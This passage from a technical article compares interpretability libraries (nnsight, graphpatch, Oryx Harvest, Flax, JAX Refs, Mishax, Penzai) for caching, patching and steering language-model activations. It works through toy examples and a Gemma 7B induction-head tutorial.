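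| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF was slower at patching for every model, usually by about half a second or less, but it saved time because the model was already loaded. The paper's statement that remote execution is faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards is therefore true only if loading time is included. For OPT-66B, the 23.3 seconds saved on loading offset the extra 0.85 seconds per batch for 27 batches. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the saving lasts for about 113 batches. Beyond those points, a researcher who has the GPUs and keeps the model loaded finishes sooner without NDIF. A sweep over every layer and token position could easily exceed either number, so the case for NDIF depends on its use by researchers who do not have the GPUs.

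Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, which spreads a model's layers over volunteers' computers. They ran private copies of both on one GPU, over a connection of about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast at plain inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching. Petals cannot run an intervention on the server, so it must send the hidden states to the researcher's machine and back during the forward pass.

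Sharing a copy of the weights saves memory, but NDIF still handled requests one at a time. In a load test, up to 100 simulated users requested the output of a random layer of Llama-3.1-8B, on prompts of at most 24 words. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because NDIF queued the requests and ran a separate forward pass for each. The paper describes a plan to combine several users' requests in one batch. It reports no timings for the 405-billion-parameter model, where each queued request would add a longer wait.

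Users can share a model safely only if one person's experiment cannot affect another's. NDIF removes its hooks after each request, and users work with copies of the parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal tool Garcon instead let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, so each user needed a separate copy of the model.

### From recorded operations to ordinary Python

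Recorded graphs share the drawbacks of `jax.jit`. In early nnsight, a `print` inside the block shows a proxy, and a condition such as `if h > 4` has no number to test. A plain Python loop over layers works because it only adds nodes, but anything that depends on a computed value needs a special construct. For example, the paper's training loop for a small adapter uses `session.iter` to go through the data and `iterator.log` to print the weights. Mistakes are also harder to trace because the failing operation runs after the block has ended, away from the line that recorded it.

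nnsight had a partial remedy from the start. It could first run the model on fake tensors, which have shapes and number types but no contents, and try out each recorded operation on them. This catches an attempt to add a vector of the wrong length before the real run begins. It cannot show the researcher that h is 5.

According to the package page for version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight*, the library has used a different mechanism since version 0.5. It reads the source code of the `with` block, exits the block without running it, and then runs the code in a worker thread alongside the model. When the code accesses a module's `.output`, the thread waits until the model reaches that module and a hook passes it the real tensor. The model then pauses until the code finishes or requests another value.

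The code inside the block can now make decisions:

```
with toy.trace(clean):
    h = toy.neuron.output
    print(h)                                     # 5
    if h > 4:
        toy.neuron.output = torch.zeros_like(h)
    y = toy.output.save()                        # 2
```

With the corrupted input, h is 1, the condition is false and y stays at 3. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, ordinary `if` statements and `print` work on real values from version 0.5 on. The package page for version 0.8.4 of NDIF's *nnsight*, released in November 2026, still shows this style and the `remote=True` option. The later versions therefore remove most of the objection about control flow and much of the one about debugging.

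Threads also require the code to read values in the order in which the model computes them. If the code reads layer 5 and then layer 2, layer 2 has already run, and the code either raises an error or waits forever. A recorded graph only had to be free of cycles, so the order of the lines mattered less. A similar problem occurs in text generation. After an open-ended loop over the generated tokens, the thread keeps waiting for another token, so the lines below the loop never run.

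Capturing source code also takes time, which adds up when a trace sits inside a loop. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) lists an option, added in December 2025, that stores the captured code for reuse. Sharing variables between prompts in a batch slows every trace, and most users do not need it, so another option turns it off. The same release rebuilt nnsight's support for vLLM, including for models split over several GPUs.

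nnsight's change of mechanism also has disadvantages. A server can easily inspect a graph made only of known tensor operations, and a compiler could in principle merge it with the model's own graph. Both are harder with arbitrary Python, which is also a larger security concern when it runs on somebody else's machine. nnsight now gives users more of the freedom of hooks, but its interventions are less like the descriptions that TensorFlow 1 could have compiled. This is probably the right choice for researchers working interactively, since nnsight already ran the model through hooks and had no compiled speed to lose.

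### Values between the modules

In the toy neuron, 2x + 1 is computed inside the module, so waiting for the module's output doesn't expose it. Later versions of nnsight provide `.source`, which rewrites the module's `forward` method so that the operations inside can be hooked. Each operation gets a name based on the code and a number. In GPT-2's attention module, the call that computes attention becomes `attention_interface_0`, and the researcher can save its output like that of any module. In the toy neuron, the researcher can get 2x + 1 as the input to the `torch.relu` call.

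These names come from someone else's source code, which can change. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a library built on nnsight, gives modules the same names in more than 50 model variants, so `model.layers_output[5]` works for both GPT-2 and Llama. For attention probabilities, nnterp depends on `.source`. Dumas warns that this access may break when Hugging Face releases a new version, for example if a variable is renamed, and that it requires a slower implementation of attention. When nnterp loads a model, it therefore checks that the probabilities it finds add up to 1 and that changing an activation affects the output.

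Lloyd's library, graphpatch, takes the graph idea in the opposite direction. nnsight's first version turned the intervention into a graph and left the model as it was. graphpatch turns the model into a graph, and the interventions are small objects that the researcher attaches to its nodes. It obtains the graph from `torch.compile`, which it uses to extract the operations and not for speed. Every intermediate tensor becomes a node with a name, whether or not it crosses a module boundary. The toy model's nodes would have names such as `neuron.add` for 2x + 1 and `neuron.relu` for h:

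```
pg = PatchableGraph(Toy(), clean)

with pg.patch({"neuron.relu": [probe := ProbePatch(), ZeroPatch()]}):
    pg(clean)       # 2, and probe.activation is 5
```

graphpatch applies the patches in order, so the probe records h before the second patch sets it to zero. The documentation does the same in GPT2-XL with a node called `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`, a multiplication inside the activation function of the 18th layer's MLP. An `AddPatch` adds a vector, which a researcher can train to produce a chosen effect, as in pyvene.

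The researcher still has to find the right node, which graphpatch's documentation acknowledges can be hard. A name like `mul_3` identifies a node only as one of several multiplications. The compiler also has to be able to capture the model. Version 0.1.0 of graphpatch needed example inputs for this. Its developer had tested it on the Hugging Face versions of Llama and GPT-2, and warned that other models might contain code it could not handle. Even so, graphpatch shows that the graph a compiler extracts from an unmodified PyTorch model contains enough information to patch values that module hooks miss.

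## The case for tagging values and transforming a pure function

JAX also extracts a graph of the whole model, but its jaxpr gives every value a new letter, so the toy function's h appears as d. Researchers who work in JAX get around this by tagging the value. The model's code passes h through a function that returns it unchanged and records a name for it in the jaxpr. Another function then takes the model and returns a new version in which the named value is an extra output (for caching) or an extra input (for patching). The new version compiles like any other JAX function, and the original model stays the same.

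### Sow, reap and plant

The clearest example is Harvest, a component of Oryx, which is an experimental library built on JAX mainly for probabilistic programming. TensorFlow's *A Tour of Oryx* introduces three functions: `sow` tags a value, `reap` collects tagged values and `plant` replaces them. For the toy function:

```
def model(x):
    h = sow(relu(2 * x + 1), name="h", tag="act")
    return x + 3 * h

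model(2.0)                                   # 17
reap(model, tag="act")(2.0)                  # {"h": 5}
plant(model, tag="act")({"h": 5.0}, 0.0)     # 15
plant(model, tag="act")({"h": 0.0}, 2.0)     # 2
```

The last three calls cache, patch and ablate h. In an ordinary call `sow` returns the value it received, so the first line of output is the usual 17. When JAX traces the function, though, the tag becomes an operation of its own:

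```
input a
b = mul 2.0 a
c = add b 1.0
d = max c 0.0
e = sow[name=h, tag=act] d
f = mul 3.0 e
g = add a f
return g
```

`reap` produces a function that runs this program and returns e under the name h. `plant` produces a function that also takes a dictionary of values and, at the `sow` line, uses the value from the dictionary instead of d. Nothing then uses b, c or d, so the compiler can delete the three lines that compute them.

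The tag "act" marks a group of sites, and the name identifies one site in the group. Both functions also accept a list of allowed names to select only some sites. `reap` returns the tagged values without the model's output, while TensorFlow's *oryx.core.interpreters.harvest.call_and_reap* documents a variant that returns both. If a model sows the same name twice, TensorFlow's Harvest can raise an error, keep the later value or append both to a list. To keep every layer's value, a loop over layers therefore needs either a layer number in each name or the append option.

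### Patching one token with a mask

A planted value has to cover the whole site, which for a language model means every token position. Patching one position therefore requires the correct values for all the others, which would come from an earlier run. If the researcher also intervenes at an earlier layer, those saved values are out of date.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team solved this with masked injection. Each site gets two extra tagged values, an array of replacements and an array of true-or-false entries, and the model computes

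new = where(mask, injected, model value)

In code, the site becomes a small function:

```
def site(name, value):
    injected = sow(jnp.zeros_like(value),
                   name=name + "_new", tag="act")
    mask = sow(jnp.zeros_like(value, dtype=bool),
               name=name + "_mask", tag="act")
    return jnp.where(mask, injected, value)

def model(x):
    h = site("h", relu(2 * x + 1))
    return x + 3 * h
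```

If nothing is planted, the mask is false everywhere and the model behaves normally. Suppose x holds three token positions and the corrupted input is [0, 0, 0], which gives h = [1, 1, 1] and y = [3, 3, 3]. To patch the middle position with the clean value, the researcher plants the mask [false, true, false] and the replacements [5, 5, 5]. The model continues with h = [1, 5, 1] and returns [3, 15, 3]. The first and last replacements have no effect because `where` takes the model's own value at those positions.

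This covers most day-to-day work. With two runs it covers any change at a single site, since the researcher can reap the value, modify it in any way and plant the result. It is awkward when changes at several layers have to build on each other. For example, suppose a researcher stacks two copies of the toy layer and steers both by adding 4. For x = 0, the first h rises from 1 to 5, so 15 enters the second layer. There h is 31, steering raises it to 35, and the output is 15 + 3 × 35 = 120. But if the researcher reaps both values from an unmodified run, they get 1 and 7, plant 5 and 11, and obtain 15 + 3 × 11 = 48. This is wrong because the 7 came from a run without steering at the first layer. A correct result takes another forward pass for each layer, which requires a lot of compute for someone who wants to insert a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination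 of a few features) at every layer of a deep model.

### Combining interventions with compilation, batching and gradients

The strongest argument for this design is that `plant(model)` is a function, and JAX's own tools take functions. Oryx builds its transformations on JAX's tracing machinery, so they work together with `jax.jit`, with `jax.grad`, which computes gradients, and with `jax.vmap`, which turns a function of one example into a function of a batch. The masked model can patch each position in turn with one call:

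```
run = plant(model, tag="act")
x, clean_h = jnp.zeros(3), jnp.full(3, 5.0)

def patched(mask):
    return run({"h_new": clean_h, "h_mask": mask}, x)

sweep = jax.jit(jax.vmap(patched))
sweep(jnp.eye(3, dtype=bool))
# [[15, 3, 3], [3, 15, 3], [3, 3, 15]]
```

Each row of the result is a separate patched run. JAX compiles the program once and reuses it for any set of masks with the same shape. The layer can vary too, because every site has its own mask. A sweep over 32 layers and 20 positions can therefore use one compiled program instead of one per layer, running in batches as large as memory allows.

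Gradients are just as direct. `jax.grad` differentiates a function with respect to its arguments, and after planting, h is an argument:

```
def effect(h):
    return plant(model, tag="act")({"h": h}, 0.0)

jax.grad(effect)(1.0)     # 3, with the first version of model
```

The answer means that y rises by 3 for each unit of h. Multiplying this slope by the difference between the clean and corrupted values of h gives 3 × (5 − 1) = 12, the same change in y that the patch produced, from 3 to 15. The match is exact because everything after h in the toy function is linear. In a deep network the product is only an estimate, but one backward pass can give the slopes for every site, so researchers use these estimates to decide which patches to run in full.

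Calling `plant` also leaves nothing to clean up, because it returns a new function and doesn't change the model. Rerunning a notebook cell that calls it gives the same answer, whereas a hook left over from the first run would apply the intervention a second time. Two jobs can also share one model.

### Capture and perturb in Flax

Flax, Google's neural network library for JAX, has tagging built in. In NNX, its current interface, a model is a Python object made of modules, much as in PyTorch. Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* sets out two methods, `sow` for reading activations and `perturb` for finding gradients at a site. The toy model can use both:

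```
class Toy(nnx.Module):
    def __call__(self, x):
        h = self.perturb("slope", nnx.relu(2 * x + 1))
        self.sow(nnx.Intermediate, "h", h)
        return x + 3 * h

toy = Toy()
y, saved = nnx.capture(toy, nnx.Intermediate)(2.0)    # 17; h is 5
```

`nnx.capture` first gives every module in the model a temporary buffer for each type of value the caller has requested, then runs the model. Each `sow` call adds its value to the module's buffer for that type. If the caller hasn't requested that type, `sow` returns `False` and saves nothing, without a warning. After the run, `capture` removes the buffers and returns their contents. Researchers can define their own types to keep, say, attention patterns separate from MLP outputs.

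In older code, `sow` also worked without `capture`, storing the value on the module, where it remained after the run. The source code of Flax (2024) still supports this but marks it as deprecated. Flax has thus moved towards leaving no state behind, although a module still holds the buffers during a captured call.

A researcher who doesn't want to add tags can pass `method_outputs` to `capture`, which saves the output of every method in every module. Flax calls this the "sledge hammer" approach. It saves roughly the same values as PyTorch forward hooks, and it also misses 2x + 1, because no method returns it.

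`perturb` solves a problem that `plant` solved by turning h into an argument. In the Flax model h is an intermediate value, so `grad` cannot differentiate with respect to it directly. `perturb` adds a new quantity δ to h and returns the sum. If g stands for the rest of the computation after h, the output is

y(δ) = g(h + δ)

dy/dδ = g′(h + δ), which at δ = 0 is g′(h)

With δ = 0 the model's output doesn't change. But δ is an input that the researcher controls, and the output responds to a small change in δ exactly as it would to a small change in h. The gradient with respect to δ is therefore the gradient at the site. For the toy function g(h) = x + 3h, so it is 3. In code:

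```
_, zero = nnx.capture(toy, nnx.Perturbation)(2.0)

def run(toy, delta, x):
    return nnx.capture(toy, nnx.Intermediate, init=delta)(x)

slopes, saved = nnx.grad(run, argnums=1, has_aux=True)(toy, zero, 2.0)
# slope is 3, h is 5
```

The first line runs the model once to create an array of zeros with the right shape for each perturbed site. `run` then executes the model with those zeros as an explicit argument, and `nnx.grad` differentiates with respect to that argument. `has_aux=True` lets `run` return the saved activations along with y. Flax's example ends by merging the gradients and activations into one structure. If the main computation uses `vmap`, the first run needs the same batch structure, or the zeros will have the wrong shape.

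The model must use the value that `perturb` returns. If it calls `perturb` but keeps using the old h, the output doesn't depend on δ and the gradient is 0. Unlike `sow`, which in NNX returns only `True` or `False`, `perturb` can change the computation, because it adds whatever number its buffer contains. Replacing the buffer's zero with 4 in the clean run gives h = 9 and y = 29, the same as steering. The Flax documentation covers `perturb` only for gradients and recommends it only for debugging, because each perturbation takes as much memory as the activation. For patching, a `jnp.where` with its own arguments is clearer.

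### Mutable references

The Ref, JAX's mutable array, can also carry h out of a compiled model, and it needs neither a transformation like `reap` nor a wrapper like `capture`. JAX also shows how to collect gradients this way, with a short helper called `stash_grads`. The helper returns its input unchanged on the forward pass, and on the backward pass it writes the incoming gradient into a Ref:

```
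@jax.jit
def model(x, h_ref, slope_ref):
    h = relu(2 * x + 1)
    h_ref[...] = jax.lax.stop_gradient(h)
    h = stash_grads(slope_ref, h)
    return x + 3 * h

h_ref, slope_ref = jax.new_ref(0.0), jax.new_ref(0.0)
jax.grad(model)(2.0, h_ref, slope_ref)     # 7
# h_ref now holds 5 and slope_ref holds 3
```

The 7 is the gradient with respect to `x`, of which 1 comes from the direct route and 6 from the route through `h`. `stop_gradient` excludes the copy in `h_ref` from differentiation, and without it this code raises an error. Getting the slope required no zero perturbation or preliminary run. Flax's reason for `perturb` is that JAX lacks a stable way to carry information out of the backward pass. `stash_grads` now offers a way, but it depends on a newer feature.

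A Ref can also supply values. If the function reads a mask and a replacement from two Refs, the researcher can change the patch between calls without adding arguments to every layer, but each site still needs its own line of code.

Using Refs also gives up some advantages of the functional approach. JAX treats any function that reads or writes an outside Ref as impure and restricts how other tools can use it. `vmap` raises an error if the function writes a batched value to a Ref that it did not receive as an argument, because a single Ref can't hold a different value for each example. Passing in a Ref with one entry per example avoids this. `jax.checkpoint`, which saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them for the backward pass, does not accept impure functions because recomputation could repeat a write. Calls to compiled functions that take Refs are also currently slower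 to start. A Ref keeps its contents until something overwrites them, so a researcher can mistake the previous run's activation for the current one.

The details are still changing. According to JAX's *Change log*, version 0.11.2, released in September 2026, fixed a crash in some combinations of `vmap`, Refs and `scan`, JAX's compiled loop.

### A forward pass as a loop

When changes build on each other from layer to layer, a researcher needs to run code at each site during the forward pass. This is usually done with a callback, as in TransformerLens, that receives the layer, name and value and returns the value the forward pass continues with. Linen, the older Flax interface, also supports this. Flax changed Linen's `sow` so that a callback can replace a sown value, provided the model uses what `sow` returns.

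DeepMind's team found callbacks clumsier than necessary and wanted an ordinary loop. In outline, steering both layers of the two-layer toy model would look like this:

```
run = iterate(two_layers, 0.0)
for layer, name, value in run:
    run.replace(value + 4)
run.result        # 120
```

The second value the loop reaches is 31, which was computed from the steered first layer, so one forward pass gives the correct 120. The same loop can apply a sparse autoencoder at every layer or remove one direction from the residual stream.

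Python has no simple way to pause a model during a forward pass and return to the loop. A generator (a function that can pause at a `yield`) would work only if every function between the loop and the site were also a generator, which would mean rewriting the model. nnsight runs the researcher's code in a second thread, but JAX is not designed for passing values between threads during a forward pass. The team instead used greenlets, from the Python library `greenlet`. Like a thread, a greenlet has its own stack of function calls, but it runs in the same thread as its caller, and only one of them is active at a time. The model runs inside a greenlet. At a tagged site, it pauses and passes the value to the loop. When the loop body finishes, the program switches back with the replacement value and the model resumes.

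Because everything happens in one thread, `jax.jit` can trace the loop along with the model. The loop body runs once per site during tracing, and the operations it adds go into the jaxpr between the model's own. The compiled loop is fast, but `value` is a tracer while the body runs, so the usual limits on `print` and `if` apply. Without `jit`, the same loop receives concrete values. A researcher can therefore develop an intervention on a small model in uncompiled JAX and compile it once the code is stable, which is a fairly good answer to the complaint that JAX is unsuited to exploratory work.

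Greenlets can also interfere with other libraries. Normally, if function f calls function g, g finishes first, and Flax and Haiku (another JAX network library) rely on this order to track which module is running. Two forward passes that alternate between greenlets break this order and cause errors that are hard to explain. DeepMind's version prevents such interleaving, so in patching, the clean run must finish before the corrupted one starts.

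### Tracers that escape

The loop most often fails when code tries to save a value from it. `jit`, `grad`, `vmap`, `checkpoint` and `scan` each create their own kind of tracer, and a tracer is valid only inside the transformation that made it. If the toy model applies `vmap` to its MLP and the loop appends h to a list, the list will hold a tracer that belongs to the `vmap`. Any calculation with that tracer after the `vmap` has finished raises an error.

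The general remedy is to bring the value out as a proper output, but the details depend on the transformation:

| Transformation | Workaround |
|---|---|
| `jit` | put the whole loop inside the compiled function and return the saved values |
| `grad` | put the whole loop inside the function to be differentiated and return the saved values through `has_aux=True` |
| `vmap` inside the model | `sow` the value inside and `reap` it outside, or switch the `vmap` off |
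| `checkpoint` | at each site, `sow` that site's contribution to the quantity to be differentiated, then add up the contributions outside with `call_and_reap` |
| `scan` over layers | the layer number is itself a tracer, so use `jax.lax.switch` to select a branch with a fixed number |

For the `checkpoint` row, suppose the researcher wants the gradient of the sum of h over all layers. The obvious loop keeps a running total, but each h belongs to a separate checkpointed layer, so the total would mix tracers from different layers. With `sow`, each layer tags its own h, and Harvest returns it as an output of that layer. The researcher can then add the values outside the layers, where they are all valid.

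These workarounds preserve most of what the loop can do, including gradients of one activation with respect to an earlier one. But the researcher has to know which transformations the model uses and where, so even saving h requires knowing more about the model's code than it would with a PyTorch hook. A leaked tracer normally causes an error as soon as the researcher uses it, though, so the mistake is unlikely to end up in a published result.

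### Tagging code that belongs to someone else

One objection to this approach is that someone must tag the sites before the model runs, and research teams seldom own the model's code. The owners may not want `sow` calls throughout it, and a team that keeps its own copy must update it whenever the original changes.

DeepMind's answer is to insert the tags when the program loads. Python parses source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a structured form of the code without its spacing and comments. The researcher writes pairs of code fragments, one to find and one to put in its place, and the tool matches them against the tree. For an untagged toy function in someone else's file `toy_lib`, the patch would be:

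```
PATCHER = Patcher(toy_lib, model=[
    "h = relu(2 * x + 1)",
    "h = sow(relu(2 * x + 1), name='h', tag='act')",
])

with PATCHER:
    reap(toy_lib.model, tag="act")(2.0)     # {"h": 5}
```

The file on disk stays the same, and the patched version exists only inside the `with` block. Researchers can also apply the patch when Python first imports the file, which is more reliable if other code has already made its own reference to the function. Since the replacement can be any code, they could also tag 2x + 1.

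This largely answers the objection, but it makes the patch depend on someone else's exact source code. The patch still works if the owners reformat the file or change other functions, but if they rename `h`, it no longer matches and the researcher has to update it. A more worrying change would leave the matched line intact but alter its meaning. For example, if the owners moved a rescaling step from after that line to before it, the patch would apply to a different quantity without an error. The team therefore recommends testing patches thoroughly, with tests that don't fail on the model owners' side, since the burden should fall on the people who patch. nnsight's `.source` has a similar weakness, because its names also come from the model's code.

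Google DeepMind's *Mishax*, the library in which the team released its greenlet and AST tools, includes a worked example for Gemma, Google's family of open models, and advises using AST patching "in moderation and with care". That advice seems right. For a group that studies one model codebase for months, writing a page of patches and some tests takes little work, and every later experiment can be compiled, batched and differentiated. Module hooks are better for someone who wants to look at five unfamiliar models in a week, because patching would require reading five codebases first. Penzai, another JAX library from the same company, avoids patching source code by making the model a data structure that the researcher can edit.

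### Which of these libraries are still maintained

JAX and Flax are under active development. JAX has had a release almost every month in 2026, and the release notes for Flax 0.12.7 list an update to a Flax guide so that it uses `nnx.capture`.

Oryx's future looks much less secure. Its latest release, version 0.2.9, is dated 10 December 2024, according to piwheels' package listing, *oryx*. JAX has changed a good deal since then. In July 2026, according to JAX, version 0.11.0 removed dozens of deprecated internal functions and classes. Oryx is especially exposed to such changes because it works through JAX's tracing machinery, so anyone who installs it today will probably need an older version of JAX.

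Mishax is a small project with 19 commits, no numbered releases, and a last change about a year ago, according to its repository listing. Inactivity matters less for Mishax than for Oryx, because Mishax's only listed dependencies are greenlet and a package for immutable dictionaries, and its AST patcher works on Python source code, not on JAX's internals. A team could copy the code into its own project and maintain it there. For tagging, a new project in late 2026 would do better to read values with Flax's `capture` and write them using `jnp.where` with explicit arguments or Refs than to start with Harvest, although Harvest is still the neatest expression of the idea.

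## The case for editing the model as a data structure

Penzai needs no tags because it builds a model as a tree of small components, each of which is one step of the forward pass. To intervene, the researcher adds or replaces a component and gets back a new model. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) presents this as an alternative to hooks, whose global state is hard to combine with JAX's pure functions.

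A PyTorch model is also a tree, but the tree is only a list of parts. Printing the earlier `Toy` module shows that it contains a `Neuron`. The formula x + 3h is in the `forward` method, which the printout leaves out. In Penzai the formula is part of the tree:

```
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Multiply(pz.nn.Layer):
    by: jax.Array
    def __call__(self, x, **side_inputs):
        return self.by * x

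# Add is the same, with "amount" and + in place of "by" and *

toy = pz.nn.Residual(pz.nn.Sequential([
    Multiply(2.0), Add(1.0), pz.nn.Elementwise(jax.nn.relu), Multiply(3.0),
]))
toy(2.0)     # 17
```

`Sequential` runs its children in order, and `Residual` adds the result to the original input. Both are combinators, components that serve only to run other components. Penzai's `Attention` is also a combinator. It has no parameters and only routes the queries, keys and values, while child layers compute the scores, apply the mask and take the softmax (which turns scores into weights that add up to 1). Penzai models also represent different settings as different arrangements of layers, instead of using `if` statements that depend on those settings.

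### The patch as an inserted layer

A patch is one more layer, which ignores its input:

```
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Patch(pz.nn.Layer):
    value: jax.Array
    def __call__(self, h, **side_inputs):
        return self.value

patched = (
    pz.select(toy)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise)
    .insert_after(Patch(5.0))
)
patched(0.0)     # 15
toy(0.0)         # still 3
```

`pz.select` starts a selection, `at_instances_of` narrows it to the relu, and `insert_after` returns a copy of the model with the new layer in place. `Patch(0.0)` would ablate h. Inserting `Add(4.0)`, one of the model's own components, steers the model and gives 29 on the clean input. `insert_before` reaches 2x + 1, the value a hook on the PyTorch neuron missed.

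Selections can be nested, which is how researchers find sites in a real transformer. Johnson's example, split into steps here, adds a layer after every attention pattern in the model:

```
attention = pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Attention)
softmaxes = attention.at_instances_of(pz.nn.Softmax)
edited = softmaxes.insert_after(new_layer)
```

The first line selects all the attention components and the second selects the softmax inside each one. A researcher can also pick the nth match, give an explicit path, or add `assert_count_is(28)`, which raises an error if the selection doesn't contain 28 items.

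### What the copy shares with the original

Because JAX arrays are immutable, ablating a weight means building a new tree that differs in one place. For the toy model's last weight:

```
no_write = (
    pz.select(toy)
    .at(lambda m: m.delta.sublayers[3].by)
    .set(0.0)
)
no_write(2.0)     # 2
```

The original tree's leaves are the numbers 2, 1 and 3. The new tree has 0 in place of the 3 and points to the same 2 and 1. `pz.select` rebuilds the containers around them, but the containers are tiny compared with a real model's weights. Gemma 7B's 7 billion parameters take 14 GB at two bytes each, so two full copies would not fit on a 24 GB accelerator. An edited Gemma fits alongside the original because it shares the original's weights in memory.

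An edit can also remove a whole component. `pz.select(toy).at_instances_of(Add).remove_from_parent()` deletes the toy model's bias, so the clean input gives h = 4 and y = 14. Penzai's *Guide* notes that removal works only for items in a list, such as the children of a `Sequential`.

Sharing is safe as long as nothing can change the shared arrays. A full Penzai model, however, stores each weight in a `Parameter`, a variable that an optimizer can update. Training the edited copy would therefore also change the original, unless the researcher freezes the parameters first.

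### Saving activations with frozen variables

To cache h, a layer needs somewhere to put it. Penzai provides a second kind of variable for this, the `StateVariable`, which a layer can write to during the forward pass:

```
@pz.pytree_dataclass
class Save(pz.nn.Layer):
    saved: pz.StateVariable
    def __call__(self, h, **side_inputs):
        self.saved.value = h
        return h

box = pz.StateVariable(None)
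saving = (
    pz.select(toy)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise)
    .insert_after(Save(box))
)
saving(2.0)     # 17, and box.value is now 5
```

A compiled function can't write to `box` directly, since it has to be pure. The researcher therefore takes the variables out of the model and freezes them, which turns them into ordinary immutable data:

```
bare, before = pz.unbind_state_vars(saving, freeze=True)

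@jax.jit
def run(bare, before, x):
    return bare.stateless_call(before, x)

y, after = run(bare, before, 2.0)     # y is 17, after holds 5
```

Inside the compiled function, `stateless_call` makes temporary mutable copies of the frozen variables, puts them back into the model, runs the model, and returns the new values in frozen form. The function is pure from the outside because it takes the old state as an argument and returns the new state.

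Penzai's first version had no mutable variables and instead rewrote the model's structure on every call. According to Johnson, the current design added mutable variables for parameter sharing, per-layer state and saved activations. Each place that saves an activation needs its own variable. If a researcher uses `insert_after` to put `Save(box)` after every softmax in a transformer, every copy writes to the same variable and only the last layer's value survives.

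### Induction heads in Gemma 7B

Penzai's main demonstration is the tutorial *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024). An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention component. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model continue a repeated passage. The tutorial's prompt is a string of 20 random digits, written twice. Gemma gives the correct next digit a probability of about 5 to 10 per cent in the first half, and of 80 to 100 per cent once it has seen four digits of the repeat.

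JAX splits the model over several TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the edits are the same as they would be on one device. A saving layer after each of the 28 softmaxes collects the attention patterns of all 448 heads. The tutorial ranks the heads by how much they attend 19 tokens back, where an induction head should look, and takes the top ten. It then inserts a knockout layer that computes

new pattern = b + mask × (pattern − b)

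Here b is an attention pattern with all its weight on the marker at the start of the text. The head works normally where the mask is 1 and attends only to the marker where it is 0. This is less disruptive than setting the pattern to zero, because these heads usually attend to the marker anyway when there is nothing to copy.

With all ten heads knocked out, Gemma could barely continue the digits, but its predictions on repeated English sentences hardly changed. Four of the ten mattered, one in block 20 and three in block 21 (Penzai's name for layers, counted from 0). Knocking out all four broke the copying, and restoring any one of them brought it back.

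The mask is an ordinary argument, so `jax.grad` can estimate the importance of every head at once. In the intact model, the gradients for the ten heads were close to zero, but with all ten removed, the gradient for one head in block 21 was 1.75, measured as the increase in the average log-probability of the correct digits per unit of mask. The heads can substitute for each other, so a researcher who computed gradients only on the intact model would have dismissed all of them.

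### Counterfactual worlds in one forward pass

Penzai's arrays can have named axes, such as "seq" for token position and "heads" for attention heads. To apply an ordinary JAX function along one axis, the researcher temporarily removes its name:

```
pz.nx.nmap(jax.nn.softmax)(array.untag("seq"), axis=0).tag("seq")
```

The function operates only on the unnamed axis, and Penzai repeats it over every named axis. Layers written this way still work when someone adds an axis they were not designed for.

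The tutorial uses this to patch without a cache. It adds an axis called "worlds", whose entries are different versions of the same run, and inserts a layer that copies activations from one world to another. For the toy model:

```
rewire = RewireComputationPaths(
    worlds_axis="worlds",
    world_ordering=("clean", "corrupted", "patched"),
    taking={"clean": From("clean"),
            "corrupted": From("corrupted"),
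            "patched": From("clean")})

three = (
    pz.select(toy)
    .at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise)
    .insert_after(rewire)
)
three(pz.nx.wrap(jnp.array([2.0, 0.0, 0.0]), "worlds"))     # [17, 3, 15]
```

Before the new layer, h is [5, 1, 1]. The layer multiplies this by a matrix of zeros and ones, with one row for each world that receives a value and one column for each world that supplies one, to give [5, 1, 5]. One forward pass produces all three numbers in the recovery score, (15 − 3) / (17 − 3). Weights other than 0 and 1 mix worlds, and a world whose row is all zeros gets zeros.

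The tutorial patches the value vectors of Gemma's four induction heads, using three worlds. The first receives repeated digits, and the second receives 40 digits without the repeat. The third receives the repeated digits, but its induction heads take their values from the second world. The third world confidently predicts digits from the first half of the non-repeating text, which it never received as input. This is good causal evidence that the model copies through these values. The reverse experiment failed. Giving the non-repeating world the heads' attention patterns from the repeating one, or both patterns and values, did not make it copy. The tutorial's guess is that later MLPs block the heads' output unless the model has already detected a repetition. The finding about Gemma is tentative because the tutorial tests these patches on a single pair of digit strings and prioritises tooling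 over rigour.

According to Penzai's *RewireComputationPaths*, running the worlds together can reduce the overhead of many small forward passes, and the whole experiment compiles into one program. Each world needs its own activations, so memory limits how many can run at once. The method copies values only between worlds at the same point in the forward pass, so to move a value from layer 10 back to layer 5, the researcher still has to save it in one run and insert it in another.

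### Replacing an MLP with a straight line

`LinearizeAndAdjust`, another of Penzai's layers, replaces a component f with its linear approximation around a chosen input a:

f(b) ≈ f(a) + f′(a)(b − a)

The toy MLP is f(x) = 3 relu(2x + 1). At a = 0 its value is 3 and its slope is 6, so the approximation is 3 + 6x. For x = 2 this gives 15, the same as the real MLP. For x = −1 it gives −3, but the real MLP gives 0 because the relu outputs 0 for negative inputs. The difference between the MLP and its approximation is the nonlinear part of the MLP's computation. `jax.jvp` computes f(a) and the correction term together, so nobody has to work out the derivative by hand.

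The tutorial combines this with six worlds to find out how the induction heads raise the logit of the correct digit, measured against the average logit of all ten digits. The first world has the four heads knocked out, and each later one opens another route for their output:

| Route added | Change in relative logit |
|---|---|
| directly to the output | +1.5 |
| through the values of later attention heads | +1.1 |
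| through the patterns of later attention heads | −0.9 |
| through the linear part of later MLPs | +3.7 |
| through the nonlinear part of later MLPs | −1.7 |

The linear part of the MLPs amplifies the heads' signal more than anything else does, and the nonlinear part cancels almost half of that amplification. Because the routes interact, adding them in a different order could give different numbers.

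Johnson says that hooks can't easily express this kind of replacement, in which the researcher runs a different computation in the module's place, at two inputs at once. Swapping the module is the natural way to do that, and PyTorch and Flax also allow it. Flax modules are mutable by default, according to Flax's introduction to model surgery. In both libraries, the swap usually changes the model itself, so the researcher has to reverse it afterwards.

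### Checking an edited model

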